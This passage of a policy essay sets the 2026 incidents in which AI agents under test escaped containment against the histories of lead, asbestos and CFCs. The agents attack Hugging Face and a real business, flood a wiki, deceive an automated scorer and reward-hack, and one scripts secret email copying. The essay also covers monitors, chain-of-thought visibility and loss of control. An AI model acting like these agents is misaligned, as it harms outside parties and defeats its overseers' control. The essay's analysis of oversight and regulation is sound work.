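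OpenAI was slow to notice many of its other cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four disclosed that week had all happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one of the four, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. An automated grader then marked some of the agent's responses as correct.

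The case of the German wiki looks more like slow disclosure. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made some 17,000 posts on the wiki, a software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the case similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published. That may be a fair description of the agents' behaviour, but publishing similar examples did not tell the wiki's owners what had happened to their site.

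OpenAI began publishing reports under a new voluntary framework later that month. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by mid-November but had told investigators of more than 80. If those figures are right, the voluntary reporting is incomplete. The larger number covers cases in which OpenAI lost control of an agent during testing, which were not necessarily successful attacks.

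The September incident adds a third possible delay, between detecting a problem and stopping it. California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. The faster detection suggests that some of OpenAI's earlier security improvements worked, but detection does little good if the run continues while staff decide what to do.

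### Pauses, investigations and a lawsuit

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the research model and closely related models, except for one little-used copy that it found on 29 July. It ended training based on the research model on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The 11-day halt after the September incident and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra came later.

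Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By September, it had disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during evaluations. One model attacked a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records there. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

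These pauses show that developers can stop when they decide to, although most lasted only weeks. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a stronger demand by the attorneys general for the company to stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. This would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but a letter cannot compel the company to comply.

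In Australia, the Medicare case led to a hearing, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether agents had reached other government systems. In the United States, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business practices, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it.

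California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. He asked for an order to end the danger and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, adds that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it was cooperating with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations. A trial could reveal internal documents from before the attack, which would be better evidence of what OpenAI knew than anything it has written since.

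Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed another case, from a few weeks earlier. An agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

### Uncontrollable systems or ordinary negligence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, regards the incidents as early failures of control. He points out that the agents broke into Hugging Face and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computers. He thinks similar events could occur in financial markets.

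The strongest evidence for his reading comes from OpenAI. The company closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another within two days, partly by discovering previously unknown flaws, so installing every available update would not have been enough. OpenAI's review of past training also found that agents cheated and probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on, because both sometimes earned a reward. Nobody intended to teach the agents this, and a better barrier would not stop them looking for ways around it.

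In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He rejects what he calls "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, likewise emphasises missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance.

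This reading explains the timing of the attack well. Staff could have stopped the run on 27 June or kept the tests switched off after 5 July, and neither step required a scientific advance. Anthropic's incidents fit this reading even better, since those models did not need to escape from anything. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software that customers use. It calculates that its new monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the attack. Both results are reassuring, but OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven attackers out of 700, and these agents shared each discovery with hundreds of others.

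The United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In July, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents, but it could still stop them, and it began shutting down their accounts and message board within hours of understanding what was happening. The attack was a preventable accident, since ordinary negligence let the agents get as far as Hugging Face. But negligence doesn't explain why so many of them joined in, and nobody yet knows how to remove the cause of that behaviour.

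### Evidence that would settle the dispute

If agents escape mainly because of poor engineering, escapes should become rare once developers apply known security practices, and stay rare as models improve. If the cause is a deeper problem in controlling agents, they will keep finding new ways out of environments that competent outside reviewers had judged secure.

A count of incidents cannot show whether agents are escaping more often. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. But people report more incidents when they use more agents and watch them more closely. Suppose agents escape 100 times in one year and the developer notices 20. The next year they escape 50 times, and better monitors catch 45. The recorded number has more than doubled, although the real number has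 halved. To show the trend, developers would need to publish the number of escapes per million runs and an estimate of how many their monitors miss.

Knowing what caused each incident would also be informative. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed independent inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and establish whether the developer's remedies address its cause. If OpenAI removed the rewards for cheating and a new model still attacked outside systems in an unfamiliar test, that would be strong evidence against the engineering explanation, whereas an end to the attacks even in such a test would support it. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so developers would have to preserve the models and logs and give investigators much wider access than they had in August.

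Noticing an attack also depends on whether people can still see what an agent is planning. The July agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, so investigators could reconstruct much of what happened, and OpenAI expects its new monitors to work for the same reason. When OpenAI evaluated its later model Astra, it found that the chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If that decline continues, a developer that follows every security practice known in 2026 could still take longer to notice the next attack.

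## How far the historical cases apply to frontier AI

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators used logs and transcripts to work out within weeks what OpenAI's agents had done. The doctors who linked asbestos to mesothelioma had to ask patients where they had lived as children. People can therefore trace a harm like the July attack to its cause much faster than in most of the older cases. But AI may also do gradual damage that such records don't show, and the histories of lead and asbestos are a better guide to that kind of harm.

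| Feature | The older cases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Days for workers who handled the concentrated petrol additive; about 40 years for mesothelioma | Minutes or days for a break-in; unknown for effects on skills, work or beliefs |
| Speed of spread | Decades for asbestos and leaded petrol | Faster than for the personal computer |
| Visibility of the cause | Good for rare diseases, poor for common ones | Good where somebody keeps logs; poor for gradual effects that have many other causes |
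| Who holds the evidence | Manufacturers for asbestos and lead; universities and public bodies for CFCs | Mostly the developers |
| Conflicts of interest | Company-funded research; a ministry that both promoted and policed farming | Developers assess their own models; some people who warn, and some who reassure, profit from AI |
| Reversibility | Lead in the air fell quickly once petrol was cleaner; CFCs stay for decades | A developer can withdraw a model it runs itself, but cannot recall published weights |
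| Has anyone seen the harm? | Yes for asbestos in 1898; no for CFCs in 1974 | Yes for break-ins; no for mass deaths or a lasting loss of control |

### Exposure and evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

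This unevenness is useful to researchers. Robert Kehoe could not show that ordinary amounts of lead were harmless, because he never found a group of people without any. Researchers who study AI can still find people who don't use it. Comparing schools or employers in one country that adopt the same tool at different dates would be fairer than comparing rich and poor countries, which differ in too many other ways. Such comparisons will become harder as the late adopters catch up.

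Frontier AI resembles leaded petrol more than CFCs in who holds the evidence. Any well-equipped laboratory could measure CFCs in the air, so DuPont could not prevent others from checking the theory. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI can run a research model that the company keeps private. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give an earlier example in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

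### Warnings from the makers

Most of the early warnings about asbestos, lead and CFCs came from people outside the industry, such as factory inspectors, doctors and university chemists. The makers usually denied the danger or asked for more proof. With AI, the heads of two leading developers have called for a slower pace. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) mentions a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. These warnings also came before any catastrophe, and warnings that go against the speaker's own interest normally deserve extra weight.

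Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, doubts that these warnings go against the speakers' interests. In July 2026 he suggested that some companies were using safety arguments to win favourable rules, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports.

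He may be right about some of the motives, since a leading company can gain from rules that burden its rivals. But a commercial motive does not make a warning false. By 1986 DuPont had commercial reasons to want international limits on CFCs, and CFCs were in fact depleting the ozone layer.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. The closest precedent for scientists raising the alarm about their own work is the 1974 pause in genetic engineering, and the alarm was probably false for most of the paused experiments. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs was convincing mainly because they had published a mechanism and numbers that others could test.

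Only some warnings about AI meet that standard. METR predicted in 2025 that models could be dangerous before release, and the events of July 2026 confirmed this. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the claim that AI could permanently escape human control. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at the University of Oxford, observes that leading experts give five different answers about whether alignment (making AI reliably follow human intentions) can be solved. By the European Environment Agency's definitions, this is uncertainty rather than risk.

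### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

The growth calculation from the asbestos case works for anything that grows at a steady rate. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and an assessment takes *A* months, then by the time the results appear the quantity is

2^(*A*/*d*)

times as large as when the assessors began.

The measure of AI progress that people most often use in this way is task length. Researchers measure how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then find the longest tasks that a model can complete at a set success rate. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. That is at least a tripling, which means the length doubled in at most about seven and a half months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK's AI Security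 Institute put it at 4.2 months in May 2026, and Anthropic put it at roughly four months in June.

If this measure doubles every four months, frontier models will score about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as high as the assessed models by the time a six-month assessment is finished.

| Time from first test to published result | Factor if task length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
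| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 months (about as long as the trial of novices in the biology laboratory) | 4 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 64 | 9 |
| 4 years (the longest interval between Montreal Protocol reviews) | 4,096 | 81 |

The last two rows are extrapolations that assume nothing changes, not forecasts. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure models that can do work that takes humans more than about 16 hours, so even checking whether the trend has continued is hard.

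Task length also doesn't measure harm, so a model that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long is not necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous. Researchers mostly measure task length on well-defined software tasks that a computer can score, whereas harm depends on who can use the model, what it can reach, how many copies are running and how well potential victims defend themselves. Suppose a certain kind of break-in takes a human expert eight hours. A model that completes half of all three-hour tasks will seldom manage it. Six months later, its successor completes half of all tasks lasting 8.4 hours, and the break-in has become practical. The same progress might change very little for an attack that takes an expert five minutes or five months. A regulator can therefore tell from the 2.8-fold increase that an assessment is out of date, but not whether the new models are more dangerous.

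The number of people exposed is closer to what the original calculation measured. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the 700 million weekly users can increase at most twelvefold. If they doubled every year, everyone would be using AI in about three and a half years. If AI caused a harm that took ten years to appear, the whole world would have been exposed for more than six years before the first typical case. Researchers would then have nobody left for comparison, whereas most people never worked with asbestos, even at the height of its use.

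### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma", a term they also used in the first edition in January 2025. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is difficult to interpret. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend any particular policy.

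Premature rules can last for decades. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited these vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament did not substantially relax the speed limits until 1896.

A small extension of the earlier rule shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose that acting costs *C* whether a government does it now or later, and that the harm would cost *H* if it is real, which has probability *p*. If the government waits, research will settle the question, but by then a share *w* of the harm will have become unavoidable. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs nothing if the harm is not real, and *C* + *wH* if it is, so its average cost is *p*(*C* + *wH*). Acting now is therefore cheaper when

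*p* > *C* / (*C* + *wH*).

Suppose a harm would be 100 times as costly as the precaution against it. If 1% of the harm becomes unavoidable while the government waits for better evidence, the government should act now only if the harm is more likely than not. If 10% becomes unavoidable, it should act now if the probability of harm is above 9%, and if 50% does, above 2%. A government has much more time to wait for evidence about a model that its developer can switch off than about one whose weights are about to be published.

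The formula makes waiting look better than it is in two ways. It does not account for Collingridge's dilemma, which implies that acting later will usually be harder than acting now. It also assumes that somebody does the research. From 1926, the American government waited for better evidence on leaded petrol but left the research to the companies that sold the product.

Developers have already faced this dilemma over biological weapons. In 2025 several of them could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. The trial published in 2026 then found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, although it was too small to exclude a moderate one. If a larger trial confirmed this, the extra safeguards would have been unnecessary against novices using those models. They inconvenienced some legitimate biologists, but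 an epidemic would be far worse, and developers can relax a filter more easily than Parliament could repeal the red flag law.

### Demands for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that industries have often called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They present three similar statements: one from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024.

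Casper and colleagues also report that a prominent article calling for "evidence-based AI policy" did not list business affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors.

The resemblance between the statements is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who asked for more evidence before the 1976 swine flu vaccination would have sounded much the same and been right. Tobacco and climate change are famous cases because the doubters were wrong, so they have the same selection problem as the European Environment Agency's cases. The article that Casper and colleagues criticise also called for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies.

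After vetoing the 2024 bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It also uses the history of tobacco and energy. Cigarette and oil companies had internal research on the harm their products did, while the public debate continued as if nobody knew. The experts concluded that governments should require AI companies to be more open and let outsiders check their claims. They also counted modelling and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm.

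One objection to the comparison with tobacco is that cigarettes hardly changed for decades, so their makers had time to learn their product's effects, whereas AI developers may not know what their newest models will do. For nine days in July, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company. Companies can disclose only what they have found out, so outside testing and publicly funded research are needed as well.

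Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper's fifteen policy goals include registering models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside assessments and protecting whistleblowers. Europe and California have since adopted versions of several of these.

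Rules about documents matter because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers. Historians know John MacGregor's reasons for leaving sick cattle in the food supply only because his private secretary recorded them.

Process rules also have drawbacks, which Casper and colleagues underestimate when they consider the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. Paperwork takes up the time of scarce experts, and a thick file can reassure officials who lack the skill to question it. But process rules would be worth having even if most warnings about AI proved false, because good records would help show which ones were false.

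### Resilience or restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose basing policy on estimates of catastrophic risk. In a passage from their 2024 book, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call estimating the probability of such a risk "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. The formulas above cannot be used without this probability, *p*.

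The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with whatever happens. For example, repairing software flaws faster protects against human hackers as well as AI agents. The essay predicts that AI will change society over decades, since organisations adapt slowly even when a technology improves fast. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. It also warns that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

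The events of July support both sides. Hugging Face showed resilience by noticing the intruders and shutting them out before OpenAI knew about the attack. But the agents attacked from inside a test, before society had adopted them, so slow adoption by customers gave Hugging Face no protection.

Resilience also helps little against a harm from which society cannot recover. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has shown such a harm to be likely, and that restrictions are sure to have drawbacks. Their policy of resilience works best for harms that are frequent and survivable. When a harm would be rare and irreversible, a government that declines to estimate its probability must still decide whether to permit the activity that might cause it, and if it does, it acts as if the risk were acceptable.

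### Safety as engineering

Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026 that the July attack had revealed two engineering problems. The testers had not isolated the agents properly, and the agents' software needed clearer limits on how it could pursue its goals. He said a company should not ship a product that isn't ready, and that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Dina reports that he also supports outside safety auditors. 董 adds that Huang regards safety and evaluation as part of technical progress (*黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*).

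According to Huang, Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on verifying its designs and 20% on creating them, while most AI laboratories spend 80% on making models more capable. A laboratory that reversed its split on the same budget would do four times as much safety work. This would be a real improvement, and Huang favours stricter containment than any law now in force requires. He also has a commercial interest in the change, since he expects the computing used for evaluation to grow tenfold and Nvidia sells the chips.

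The comparison with chips is imperfect because testers have no complete specification to check an agent's behaviour against. An engineer can specify exactly what a circuit should output for every pair of numbers it multiplies, and then check that it does, but nobody can write down everything an agent should and should not do on the internet.

Huang also says in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised access are sufficient. Liability works well if victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Hugging Face could identify who harmed it within days, but a child harmed by leaded petrol in 1950 never could. Companies also can't pay in full for very large harms. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth, so the threat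 of a lawsuit won't make it as careful as it should be.

Someone must also decide when a laboratory has lost control. Under Huang's own rule, OpenAI should probably not have restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

Huang's harshest criticism is of alarm. He called the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton irresponsible for giving a 10% chance of societal destruction, a figure he thinks has no basis in science. He pointed out that Hinton had once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, based on a forecast that proved wrong. It is fair to trust a forecaster less after a confident mistake, and the MMR scare shows that alarm can itself do damage. But Huang told CBS News that the chance of the world ending in 2030 is 0%, and nobody has data to support an exact zero either. The probability may well be very low, but with a harm this large, the difference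 between very low and zero matters.

CBS News asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang why people should trust him when demand for AI chips had made his company worth $5.3 trillion. He replied that Nvidia's success depends on customers using AI safely. That holds when customers notice a harm and blame the product for it. But the Ethyl Corporation sold leaded petrol profitably for decades because the harm fell on children who had not bought it.

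### Comforting and alarming comparisons

*黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang describes AI as a new industrial revolution and compares it with electricity and the internet. According to Fortune (2026), he said in June that society would adapt to AI as it had to cars, although at the time he also saw a need for some government regulation and safety standards.

Rosen thinks such comparisons create a false sense of security, because they suggest that people already know how to handle the change. She argues that AI differs from earlier revolutions in its speed and scale, and that governments know little about models that companies have not released. The history of cars is also less comforting than Huang implies. Society introduced driving tests, seat belts and crash standards after a great many deaths, and cars ran on leaded petrol for more than half a century.

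Rosen's argument applies to alarming comparisons too. If AI is too unusual for electricity to be a guide, asbestos may be a poor guide too. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals whose dangers DuPont knew about long before the public did. It also describes where the comparison fails. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited and the physics of radiation is stable, whereas a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is. Many models also produce text and images, so restricting them affects free expression, which restricting a solvent does not.

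The same essay points out that each comparison implies a view of who should be in charge. People who liken AI to nuclear weapons tend to want arms control and a small group of security-cleared experts. Those who liken it to electricity want investment and few obstacles, and those who liken it to social media want rules about content.

The older cases are most useful for understanding institutions. The chemistry of tetraethyl lead has no counterpart in software, but the Bureau of Mines' contract with Ethyl closely resembles an evaluator's contract with an AI developer. Both give the company being examined some control over what the examiner may publish. This control weakens the evidence whether the product is a fuel or a model, and the only difference when technology develops faster is that people have less time to correct the problem.

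### Risks that companies stop tracking

Developers also decide which dangers to look for. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard found that a risk tends to stay on a company's list if it is severe, easy to measure and audit, and cheap to address without losing ground to competitors. He calls the risks that companies neglect "orphan risks". He built the paper on a draft he had produced with an AI model, but readers can check his account against the companies' public documents.

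Maynard's main example is OpenAI's treatment of persuasion. In December 2023 the company listed it as one of four dangers to track, alongside hacking, weapons and models that act autonomously. It removed persuasion in April 2025, when it limited the list to harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 "harmful manipulation" appeared in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. Maynard saw little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, but the law had started to influence which dangers OpenAI listed.

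A severity threshold can miss harms like those of leaded petrol. Losing five IQ points is not a grave injury to any one child, and nobody in 1926 could have calculated the harm to a whole population. A company using OpenAI's criteria would probably have left leaded petrol off its list of risks.

OpenAI could reply that a framework for catastrophes has to be narrow, because a company that tracks every risk will not examine any of them properly. It also continued to deal with persuasion through its usage policies. Maynard answers that those policies had no published thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was meeting them. Both points are reasonable, so it is sensible to let companies keep short lists of catastrophes if a public body keeps a longer list and checks what the companies leave out.

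### Slow harms

AI could do cumulative damage to people's skills, beliefs or job prospects. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of hiring software that consistently ranks certain people slightly too low. Candidates know when they are rejected, but nobody notices that the rankings are skewed.

Suppose a program that screens job applications cuts one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. No applicant could detect the difference from their own result. Researchers would need about 13,500 applications from that group, and as many from equally qualified applicants outside it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Among a million applicants from the group, 10,000 would lose an interview. A company that sells the software might have enough data to find the problem in an afternoon, while an outsider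 might never get that data.

The lessons of lead and asbestos apply fairly directly to AI harms that take years to appear. Public bodies should pay for long-term studies before anyone has proved harm. These studies should include children and others whom the developers' tests leave out, and should start while some people are still unexposed. Nobody should be reassured by a low count of current victims until enough time has passed for harm to appear.

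Herbert Needleman had to collect milk teeth to learn how much lead children had absorbed. Researchers studying AI could measure exposure more easily from AI companies' records, which can show what a person used, when and for how long. Access to these records would need strict privacy protection, and companies may delete them before anybody knows which ones matter.

AI's harms are harder to study because the models keep changing. Asbestos manufacturers could say that sick workers had been exposed under older, worse conditions. AI developers can similarly say that a harm came from an older, worse model, and every model in a ten-year study will be obsolete by the time the study is finished. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying features that persist from one model to the next, such as a tendency to flatter users or do their homework.

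### Sudden harms

An attack by AI agents is more like an industrial accident than a disease. It is often clear that something has gone wrong, and investigators can usually find the cause if somebody has kept the logs. Some sudden harms would be harder to trace. A person who used a published model on a private computer to help make a virus might leave no record that anyone could find.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on one. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-replicating program written by a graduate student, halted about 10% of the early internet in under 24 hours. Nobody had been watching for such an event. The US government then set up the first team to coordinate responses to computer emergencies.

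A harm can be recognised quickly and still take decades to control, as happened with American steamboat accidents. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed a safety law that year. But the law required "suitable" lifeboats without defining the word, and it left local judges to appoint inspectors when few people understood steamboats and had no financial interest in building them. In 1852, 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people, Congress passed stricter rules. Enforcement remained patchy, and in 1865 the overloaded *Sultana* exploded, with an estimated death toll of over 1,700. Congress did not create a central inspection service with broad powers until 1871.

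People had known for 33 years that boilers exploded before there were precise standards, independent inspectors and an authority able to enforce the rules. Frontier AI has the same three gaps. The duties in the White House accord are vague, evaluators depend on developers for access, and none of the four sets of rules described earlier requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training a model.

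For sudden harms, the useful precautions are barriers that outsiders have tested, prompt reports of near misses, and authority to stop a dangerous test. Waiting for statistics is a poor strategy because a disaster can follow a good record. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight. Even with all 24 earlier shuttle flights included, the rate could have been as high as 12%. Engineers with so short a record have to study how the system might fail. Some shuttle engineers had done this and warned against the launch.
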